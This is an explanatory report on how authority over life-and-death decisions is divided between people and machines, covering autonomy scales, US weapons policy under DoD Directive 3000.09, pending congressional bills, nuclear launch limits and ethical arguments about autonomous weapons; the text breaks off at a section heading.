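# Decision authority for machines in life-and-death decisions: the rules that limit it and how trust may change them

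## How decision authority is divided between people and machines

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a decision that takes effect. In warfare, aviation, road transport and medicine, machines now make or propose decisions on which people's lives depend. Many rules reserve those decisions for a person, or require a person to watch the machine and step in when it goes wrong. Some of these rules would loosen if the machines became good enough, while others would stay however capable they became, and a rule's wording does not always make clear which kind it is.

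Software in the Bullfrog, a gun turret for shooting down small drones, finds a drone, tracks it and aims the gun, but a person currently authorises each shot. This is because US policy, set out in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The turret could also fire by itself. Brice Cooper, chief strategy officer of its maker, Allen Control Systems, called it "fully autonomous-capable" and said the company was waiting for the government to determine its needs, Futurism reported. On 20 July 2026, the company announced an agreement to supply the turret for a US Marine Corps light air defence vehicle, according to Janes. The company puts the cost of a kill as low as $10, TechSpot reported, while the missiles that forces now fire at cheap drones can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

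The Marines could remove the approval step without changing the turret's aim at all. They would be changing who has the right to fire.

### Capability, authority, responsibility and trust

Capability is how well a machine performs a task under stated conditions. For the turret, this could be the share of drones of a given size that it hits at a given range and in given weather. Authority is permission to perform the task. A designer, a commander or a legislature grants it, usually in advance, and can withdraw it even if the machine's capability hasn't changed. The right to do a task differs from the right to change who does it. For example, a driver who may switch a car's automation on and off has both rights, while a car that steers itself but can only suggest handing back the wheel has only the right to steer.

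Being responsible for a task means having a duty to see that it is done properly and being open to blame if it is not. People assign responsibility before the task and judge it afterwards. Nobody can fine or imprison a gun turret, so any responsibility that seems to belong to the machine falls on the people and companies behind it.

Around 2012, researchers connected with HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars and trucks, set out how these things ought to fit together. Nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, and nobody should have more authority than ability:

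responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

It is unfair to blame operators for something they had no right or no means to prevent, and unwise to give a decision to a person or machine that cannot make it well. Ability includes both skill and resources such as time, tools and staff, so a skilled person with no time has very little ability. The researchers' extreme example of a bad arrangement was a machine that does all the controlling while a person keeps all the responsibility.

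The inequality limits how much authority a machine may have but doesn't require that it have any. A turret that can fire alone but isn't allowed to doesn't violate the principle. Capability alone therefore doesn't show that a machine should have more authority. The argument needs another premise, usually that more people will die if the authority is withheld, which is sometimes true. A common maxim in automation design is that "the human must have final authority over the automation". Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) objected in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems* that whether the maxim is correct depends on the context, and used probability theory to argue for machines that take over authority on their own initiative.

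Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a machine, and trustworthiness is how much the machine deserves that trust. People can trust a machine more or less than it deserves. A marine may trust a poor turret because it hit the last ten drones, or refuse to rely on a good one after a single miss. Engineers call trust calibrated when a person's reliance on the machine matches its reliability in the current conditions. A person who trusts too much tends to accept the machine's output without checking it enough, which psychologists call automation bias.

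A machine's trustworthiness is harder to establish than its capability. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other machines that act physically, defines trustworthiness as "sustained safe success" and applies this to the whole deployed system: the software, hardware, environment, evidence, and arrangements for who may intervene. A high average score can hide rare and severe failures, and a good score in a restricted test is weak evidence of how the machine will perform in other conditions. For example, if the Bullfrog hits every target on an empty desert range, the Marines learn something about its aim but almost nothing about how it would behave over a harbour where friendly drones are also flying.

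### Supervisory control and the ten levels

Much of the vocabulary for dividing authority comes from work on undersea robots in the 1970s. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, remote control was clumsy because of delay and noise, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the work alone. Engineers settled on supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it do the task and can intervene.

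A robot arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology illustrates one way to divide decisions between a person and a machine. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator stored a short program that made the arm grip the nut, turn it half a revolution, then pull. If the resistance to the pull exceeded a set force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the turn. If the resistance was lower, the nut was free and the computer returned control to the operator. The operator could also take over at any point by pulling a control stick, or halt everything with a stop button. The machine made the small decision of whether the nut was off, but a person had chosen the goal and the test, and could overrule the result.

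People at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. To counter that notion, Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of ten levels. In the form that later writers usually cite, it runs roughly like this:

| Level | What the computer does | Position of the person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help | In the loop |
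| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | Out of the loop |
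| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | Out of the loop |

The terms in the right-hand column came later and fit only approximately. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the particular action.

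For life-and-death decisions, the important boundary lies between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the computer needs the person's approval to act, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the person stops it. Sheridan and Verplank originally described level 6 as giving the person plenty of time to stop the computer. The later wording allows only a restricted time, and much of a veto's value depends on that difference.

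Critics complained that the scale didn't help designers choose a level. Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that it was never meant to. Regulators still found such scales useful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, included a table of automation levels, from high to low, in *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard.

### Four functions, and two decisions taken apart

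A single number for a whole system's level of automation does not show which parts of a task the machine decides. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides any task into four functions, each of which can have a different level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A weapon may find objects almost fully automatically but leave the choice of target to a person.

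Some existing weapons already divide decisions between people and machines. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that some precision-guided munitions move and detonate by themselves while people choose their targets. A Samsung sentry gun has the reverse arrangement, with motion detectors that pick out targets and a trigger that is not autonomous. Calling either weapon "autonomous" or "not autonomous" leaves out which functions the machine controls, which a rule-maker needs to know.

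*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a drone attack about two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants, probably the first people to die in an attack by autonomous drones. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, AI identified the targets. Once people have picked the area, he said, "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Manufacturers have reasons to make their machines sound effective, but in his account people chose the area and left identifying the targets to software.

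Now take a car approaching a stopped lorry while the driver looks at a phone. The HAVEit researchers gave their test vehicles a limited right to take control in an emergency of this kind. The two events divide as follows:

| Function | Drone attack | Emergency braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acquiring information | The drones search an area that people chose | The car's sensors watch the road; the driver ought to, but is looking at a phone |
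| Analysing it | Software identifies targets | Software recognises an imminent collision and warns the driver |
| Deciding | People choose the area and the launch; software chooses whom to hit | The driver has the first chance; software decides if the driver does not respond |
| Acting | The drones strike with nobody intervening | The car brakes; the driver may override it |

In the drone attack, people exercised their authority once, before launch, and it covered everyone who happened to be in the field. They made no separate decision about either of the men who died. Responsibility is also harder to trace, because a weapon that works without a data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Investigators then have little evidence to check whether the attack was lawful.

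The braking car has authority for a few seconds, in one kind of situation, and the driver always keeps the right to take it back. Under the researchers' own principle, the driver should lose that right when the car intervenes, because the driver is then too slow to respond and has more authority than ability. The researchers knew this but accepted the inconsistency because the liability rules and regulations of the time required that a driver could always override the car, regardless of reaction time.

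### What a two-second veto is worth

People use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely, even about a single weapon. According to TechSpot, a person authorises each shot the Bullfrog gun turret fires, which puts a human in the loop. Janes calls the turret fully autonomous with a human "on the loop". These descriptions cannot both be true of the same firing mode. If the operator does nothing, the turret will fire with a human on the loop but not with a human in the loop.

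Even a correct label leaves out how much time the person has. Suppose that an attack drone flies at 40 metres per second and the turret first detects it at 400 metres (these are round numbers, chosen for illustration). The drone will arrive in ten seconds. Say the turret needs three seconds to identify it and take aim, and the last five for firing, since the first burst may miss. The person gets what remains:

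10 − 3 − 5 = 2 seconds

Noticing the prompt and looking at the screen might take half a second, and moving a hand to the button another half. That leaves about one second for judgment. In that time an operator can see that the object is a drone. Finding out whose drone it is would take a radio call, so the operator has to rely on the software's label for that.

The operator has a real right to refuse, which a lawyer could cite afterwards, but no independent grounds for using it. The operator also has a strong reason not to use it, because a mistaken refusal lets the drone through. Moving the operator from in the loop to on the loop changes what happens by default but gives the operator no more information. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene effectively. A two-second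 veto gives the operator authority but very little information or time. If a court then blamed the operator for shooting down a friendly aircraft, it would assign responsibility beyond the operator's ability, which the HAVEit principle forbids.

The US government has accepted that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve a weapon's recommendations exercises little judgment, if any. Its delegation said this at an international meeting on autonomous weapons, in a statement that Firlej and Taeihagh quote. TechSpot similarly concludes that the last press of the button on the Bullfrog means little once AI has selected, tracked and recommended the target.

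If the turret detected the drone at 1,200 metres, the same calculation would give the operator 22 seconds, perhaps enough for the radio call. A commander could also decide in advance to keep friendly drones out of the area for an hour and let the turret fire at anything that enters during that time. The commander would not approve individual shots, but may still have exercised more judgment than the operator with the button. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether this counts as enough human control. According to Small Wars Journal, the central policy challenge is deciding where in the targeting process human control must stay.

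### Who sets the limits

Many groups influence how decision authority is divided between people and machines. Legislatures can require a licensed driver or a doctor's signature. Regulators can refuse to certify an aircraft or a medical device, and armed forces write their own weapons policies. Suppliers can forbid certain uses by contract. Professions and their unions can insist on keeping a trained person at the controls, and insurers can decline a risk or charge more to cover it. Members of the public can vote or refuse to ride in an automated vehicle. A machine that one group accepts may still be unacceptable to another.

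Firlej and Taeihagh found that two US departments treated human control differently. The Department of Defense had written human judgment into its rules for weapons, while the Department of Transportation, in its automated vehicle guidance AV 3.0, no longer assumed that a vehicle needs a human driver. They also distinguish two ways of keeping control. Direct control concerns how far a machine depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control concerns how far the machine's performance can be trusted, which designers and testers establish before anyone uses it. A manufacturer can meet a rule that accepts indirect control by proving the machine's performance, but a rule that requires an operator with an override applies however good the test results are.

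A limit depends on performance if it would fall away once the machine had proved safer than the person it would replace, in the conditions where people meant to use it. A rule that keeps a safety driver in a test vehicle until the evidence is in presumably depends on performance. The Bullfrog's approval step is harder to classify, since its maker talks as if the government might simply decide one day that it no longer needs the step. The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, is clearer. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) starts from the premise "Machines should not decide who lives or dies", which mentions no hit rate or error rate, and calls for a ban on autonomous weapons directed against people.

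## United States rules on human judgment over weapons

The approval step on the Bullfrog gun turret is based on an internal order of the US military, which the defence secretary can change without asking Congress. The Department of Defense first issued the order in 2012 and replaced it on 25 January 2023 with *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

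The directive covers armed platforms and guided munitions that can select targets. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers manually.

According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the new version made only minor refinements. The Arms Control Association thought the revision's apparent purpose was to make autonomous weapons easier to field by clarifying how the department reviews them. Both can be right, because even minor clarifications can help applicants pass a review.

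### Three classes of weapon

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys enemy radars by itself, arguably fits this definition, according to Just Security. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are a subclass in which an operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

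A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may do almost everything else on its own, including finding and identifying possible targets, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in on them.

Semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to having a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to having one on the loop. The match is loose because the semi-autonomous class includes "fire and forget" missiles, which find their target only after launch. Crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in the missile's view when its seeker switches on. If something else is there, the missile may hit it, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous.

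A weapon's class also depends on what people intend it to do. The US defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But according to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. The drone is semi-autonomous when used that way, although it could be autonomous.

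### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of senior officials, but the directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only equipment as targets
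- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again selecting only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

Under this list, the Bullfrog is semi-autonomous and exempt if a person must authorise each shot and the turret has no other intended mode. If the Marines then added a mode in which it fires unless the operator stops it, the turret would become a supervised autonomous weapon that shoots at drones to protect a vehicle. The second exemption seems to cover this use if the vehicle has a crew, and the third may apply if it doesn't. The Marines could therefore probably move the operator from in the loop to on the loop without senior review.

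They would still have to test the turret, review its legality and document why the exemption applied. The operator would also have to be able to end an engagement before it caused unacceptable damage. That is hard to reconcile with a two-second veto, though the directive sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene.

Autonomous weapons that are not exempt need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. All three reviewers must approve at each stage.

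Before development, the officials mostly examine a design and a set of plans. They verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must keep engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or seek further input from the operator. The officials also need a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.

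Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers check that its developers have tested it under realistic conditions, including enemy attempts to defeat it, and have shown that they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Training must also be ready, lawyers must have finished their review, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's data, use or surroundings that could make it fail.

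Neither review sets a maximum error rate. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but contains no thresholds itself. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly doesn't require the lowest possible risk, which would mean a weapon that never fires. The directive also contains no comparison between the machine and the soldier it would replace, so proof that a weapon made half as many mistakes as a soldier would be useful evidence but wouldn't entitle its developer to approval.

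### Testing, modified weapons and urgent need

The testing duties apply even to weapons that are exempt from senior review. After the first round of operational testing, the military must keep collecting data and retest changed software to make sure its critical safety features still work. If a change gives the weapon a new operating state, the military must test that state separately.

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees much of this work. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds. Such a cut would leave the testing rules in place but make them harder to enforce.

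An approved weapon needs both reviews again if changes to its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what the officials approved. A weapon approved for use over open desert, for example, could need new approval before the military used it over a busy harbour. Frequent software updates can make this rule hard to apply. A developer may update a target-recognition model every few weeks, and after a year the model may have changed a great deal even though no single update was substantial. The rule's wording supports comparing each new version with the one the officials originally approved, which would solve this problem as long as someone made the comparison.

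In cases of urgent military need, any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review. A waiver doesn't cover the testing duties, the armed services' own legal reviews or the requirement for appropriate human judgment. Waivers have no expiry date, so a weapon fielded under one could apparently stay in use without the officials ever reviewing it.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

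"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Horowitz said in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. The first review comes only when a weapon is about to enter formal development, so the directive doesn't cover early research. Officials could approve a weapon that chooses human targets and that nobody can stop, if they concluded that people had exercised enough judgment in designing and launching it and that its use would be lawful.

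In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That description of the directive is wrong. The 2023 text never uses the phrase "in the loop". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it explains how to get such a weapon approved.

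The official may have been using "in the loop" loosely, to mean that a person always decides to activate the weapon. By that definition, the operators who launched the drone attack near Bakhmut were also in the loop, even though software chose whom to hit. Or the official may have been describing current practice. Just Security has found no reports of the US military deploying offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but no direct statement from the department that it does not deploy them. If a person does approve every attack today, the department could end that practice without changing the directive.

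Outsiders can't check how often the department has used the senior review or how often weapons have passed it. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and which weapons have gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). There is no published count of approvals, refusals or waivers. The lack of data seriously weakens any claim that the process works or that it delays good weapons.

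### The formation that scatters

Just Security uses a hypothetical case to show how the definitions can fail. Aerial reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to attack it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have split up to find cover.

At launch, the swarm counts as a semi-autonomous weapon because an operator has selected a specific target group. The directive's examples of such a group include "a particular formation of enemy tanks". If the swarm has no autonomous mode, it doesn't need senior approval.

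The result depends on how the drones look for the tanks. If a reconnaissance aircraft has watched the formation the whole time and sends the swarm each tank's position, the drones attack the same tanks that the operator chose. There is a good argument that these tanks are still a specific target group, although the directive calls for a "discrete group" and doesn't specify how far apart its members can be.

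If instead nobody keeps watch and the drones search for anything that looks like the right model of tank, the swarm is acting as an autonomous weapon. The software is selecting the targets, because the directive rules out treating a model of tank as a specific target group.

The brigade might limit the search to a fixed area, but that wouldn't change the classification, which depends on who selects the targets. The area would also have to be very large. If a tank can drive at 30 kilometres per hour (a round number, for illustration), it can be 10 kilometres away by the time the swarm launches. Even without allowing for the swarm's flight, the search area is a circle of

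π × 10² ≈ 314 square kilometres

Other tanks could be inside that circle, including friendly ones and ones whose crews are trying to surrender.

If the designers meant the swarm to search in this way, it should have gone through both senior reviews. If they didn't, a commander who used it this way would break the directive, which forbids using a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval. The swarm should instead break off or ask an operator to select new targets. If the enemy has jammed its radio link, it can only break off, and the tanks escape. Commanders who expect jamming therefore have a strong reason to want a swarm that can search by itself.

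A perfect record of recognising tanks would help such a swarm pass its reviews, but wouldn't make it semi-autonomous. It also wouldn't settle who was responsible if the swarm attacked unlawfully. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for attacks on targets the drones found later.

### The order to rewrite the directive

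On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, also requires a yearly review. Until then, department rules had required officials to reissue, update or cancel the directive only once a decade. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

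The memorandum offers few clues about what the update should change. It tells the national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to make sure the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which a human on the loop could provide. It never uses the phrase "human judgment" and mentions human oversight only once, when it accuses competitors of disregarding it. The Pentagon could probably comply whether it kept the existing standard or weakened it.

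The department does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The update may be late, or the department may have issued it without making it public. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the new rules on military AI may stay secret. The 2023 version is the latest public text, and there is no public evidence of what any newer version changes.

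Meanwhile, plans for using autonomous weapons have moved ahead. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other unmanned systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command is meant to help the armed forces build such systems quickly and cheaply.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect US forces and their allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Horowitz, who had worked on the 2023 version, was less worried and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. But reliability is only part of what the directive protects, since a reliable weapon can still attack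 targets that no person has considered.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update's definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that chooses targets and directs drones, as well as the drones themselves. The 2023 directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. If software picks a building and a person orders a missile strike on it, the missile is at most semi-autonomous and needs no senior review, even if the person hasn't checked the software's choice.

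US forces used AI models to help identify targets in the war in Iran, NOTUS reports. Early in the war, they mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. It isn't clear that AI played any part in choosing the school. Either way, a review limited to weapons that fire without an operator's choice would not have covered the target list.

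The proposal by CSIS, a Washington research institute, would apply the directive to any software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill." That could include a lot of ordinary military software, and three senior officials could hardly review it all. A narrower rule for software that ranks or recommends targets would address most of the problem.

### Proposals in Congress

A defence secretary can reverse a predecessor's directive but cannot overturn a law. In 2026 several members of Congress tried to make human judgment over weapons a legal requirement, partly in reaction to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. They worked mainly through the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, for fiscal 2027.

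The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Liang reports that the draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. But it would also put the senior review into law and require the Pentagon to ensure that its personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. This goes a little further than the directive, which requires only that a weapon's design allow such judgment. An operator who approves every target without looking would not meet the draft's requirement, though the weapon might still meet the directive's design rule.

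The Senate draft doesn't define "appropriate" either, but it requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon keep records of how it selected its targets. Read strictly, the supervision requirement would rule out a drone designed to keep hunting for targets after losing contact with its operator. The directive would allow such a drone if officials approved it.

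The House committee's shorter draft told the Pentagon to update the directive and consider many of the same issues, but let it decide most of the details. That would give Congress little to enforce if the Pentagon considered an issue and then decided to do nothing.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a separate, stricter bill, the HALO Act, on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. The table compares the bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), with the directive and the Senate committee's draft.

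| | 2023 directive | Senate committee draft | HALO Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human role | Design must allow appropriate levels of human judgment | Personnel must exercise appropriate levels of human judgment | A designated commander must exercise ultimate discretion, judgment and control |
| Senior review | Before development and before fielding, with four exemptions | Puts the existing review into law | Same two stages, with narrower exemptions |
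| Records | Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and its data | Records of target selection, and a store of incident reports | Also requires records of what operators did |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | AI may not decide to launch or detonate | AI may not replace people in steps critical to the president's decisions |

The directive exempts a semi-autonomous weapon if it has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously, but the HALO Act would exempt it only if it lacks the capability to do so. The Bullfrog can already fire by itself, so it would not qualify under the Act's narrower test. The turret could still be exempt as a supervised defence against drones. However, the bill removes the exemption for defending bases and crewed vehicles if the area covered by the weapon includes dense population or essential civilian infrastructure, so a turret protecting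 a vehicle in a city would need senior approval.

For the scattered tanks, the bill would require a designated commander to review the situation before the swarm attacked unauthorised targets or materially expanded its target set. An unmanned weapon that lost communications could not select targets "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator". Because the same sentence refers to general classes and specific types of target, an operator might argue that choosing all tanks of a particular model before launch counted as selecting them. If the drafters want to prevent that kind of search, they should prohibit it explicitly.

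The bill's accountability rule has a different problem because it defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That officer could be a general who knows nothing about the particular attack. The bill requires the general to exercise ultimate control, but high rank doesn't give someone the time or information to do so. Under the HAVEit principle that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability, an officer closer to the operation would often be a better choice.

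Three members of the House introduced another bill on 17 July. *Barrett, Beyer, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Require Human Oversight* (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, 2026) describes it as requiring "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" for intentionally lethal strikes. If the bill's text also uses "or", oversight would be enough, and nobody would have to approve each strike.

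None of these proposals had become law by 8 December 2026. That day, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill, based on the version their committee reported in June and the one the House passed on 22 July. The House and Senate both published versions that day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that some differences remained between them. The committee drafts therefore show what each side wanted before the negotiations, and the final law may differ.

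The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the House version of the negotiated text, includes a section on standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones. Congress is thus preparing for more weapons like the Bullfrog while debating who should authorise their shots.

### Nuclear launch

With nuclear weapons, US officials have been more willing to set a limit that doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. After meeting in Peru in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement created no treaty obligation and gave neither country a way to check the other's systems.

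The US defence authorisation law for fiscal 2025 includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. The provision is not a ban with penalties.

The Senate committee's 2026 draft would go further and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", Liang reports. Members of both parties had proposed such a ban in 2023. The ban has no exception for an AI that outperforms people in simulations, and developers could not build a record of how an AI performs in real nuclear wars.

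The prohibition covers the decision to launch but not all the information behind it. Suppose software wrongly reports incoming missiles and the president has ten minutes to respond. The president would make the decision, as the draft requires, but might have no independent way to check the warning. The HALO Act would address more of this problem by forbidding the use of AI to remove people from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. But an officer who passed on the warning without being able to verify it would add little protection.

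Another gap is the use of AI to target nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban in June 2026, but the Senate committee left it out of its draft. Under the draft, AI could still help choose which city or missile base a weapon would hit, as long as a person decided to launch it.

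## Arguments and treaty proposals for limits that do not depend on performance

A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would apply however well the AI performed in tests. Many governments and campaigners, along with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), want a similar limit on weapons that choose human targets on an ordinary battlefield. They can't defend it just by listing the mistakes today's machines make, because engineers may fix those. If a weapon wrongly killed half as many civilians as human soldiers would in the same place, anyone who still wanted to forbid it would have to explain why the extra deaths from using soldiers were acceptable.

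### Arkin's case for the machines

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known case for such weapons. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he started from how people behave in war, citing a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines surveyed reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

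Arkin thought robots could do better than human soldiers, mainly because a robot doesn't have to protect itself. If a man at a checkpoint reaches into his coat, a frightened soldier may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot can wait to see what comes out, and the army risks only the robot. Robots also don't take revenge for dead friends. Arkin hoped they would be less prone to the human error of ignoring evidence that conflicts with expectations. The crew of the US warship Vincennes made this error in 1988, when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

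His design included an "ethical governor", software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes to fire and the weapon. It checks each proposed shot against prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the shot if any of them applies. It also checks that the robot's orders call for force. Then it estimates the civilian harm from the available weapons and aim points, looks for a less harmful option, and blocks the shot if the harm would still be too great.

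Arkin asked that robots do better than soldiers on narrow missions, not that they be perfect. He supported a moratorium until robots met that standard. Unlike a permanent ban, such a moratorium depends on performance.

His evidence about people is stronger than his evidence about robots, because he tested the governor mainly in simulated missions. Even a governor that perfectly applies a rule against shooting civilians won't protect a farmer if the sensors have classed him as a fighter. But human control doesn't guarantee restraint either. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to United Nations figures in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and people were still controlling drones remotely.

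Governments now make Arkin's argument too. Russia's delegation told a preparatory meeting in September 2026, without giving figures, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### Dignity

In a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called on countries to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. Much of the report was about practical risks, but he also argued that a machine should not have power over human life because it has no morality and cannot die. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, had reached a similar conclusion in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compared killing in war to a criminal trial, where the accused has a right to have people consider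 the case as well as a right to an accurate verdict.

The argument has three steps:

1. Nobody may take a person's life without considering the reasons for and against doing so.
2. A machine doesn't consider reasons. It matches sensor readings to a description of a target.
3. So a machine that chooses whom to kill wrongs that person, even if the person is a lawful target.

None of these steps mentions an error rate. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, similarly told NPR that the problem of algorithms deciding who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology."

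The best reply is that armies have long killed without considering individuals. A gunner who shells a line of trees does not know who is under them, and the law of war often permits the attack. If dignity requires someone to think about each victim, it rules out most artillery as well as autonomous weapons. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner decided to attack that place at that moment and could have decided not to, but the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut also chose a place and a moment.

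The bystanders' interests also matter. Suppose soldiers clearing a town would wrongly kill 20 civilians and machines would wrongly kill 10. Sending the soldiers for the sake of dignity would mean accepting ten more civilian deaths, though those civilians would presumably rather live. Heyns could rightly reply that a soldier can show mercy and spare an enemy whom the law would allow him to kill. But soldiers can also be cruel, and Arkin's survey suggests that cruelty isn't rare.

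Given these replies, the dignity argument holds only in a narrower form. It is most persuasive against a weapon that targets individuals who match a profile, such as any adult carrying something shaped like a rifle, because nobody has considered even where and when a particular person will die. It is much weaker against a turret that shoots down drones, which carry no people.

### The responsibility gap

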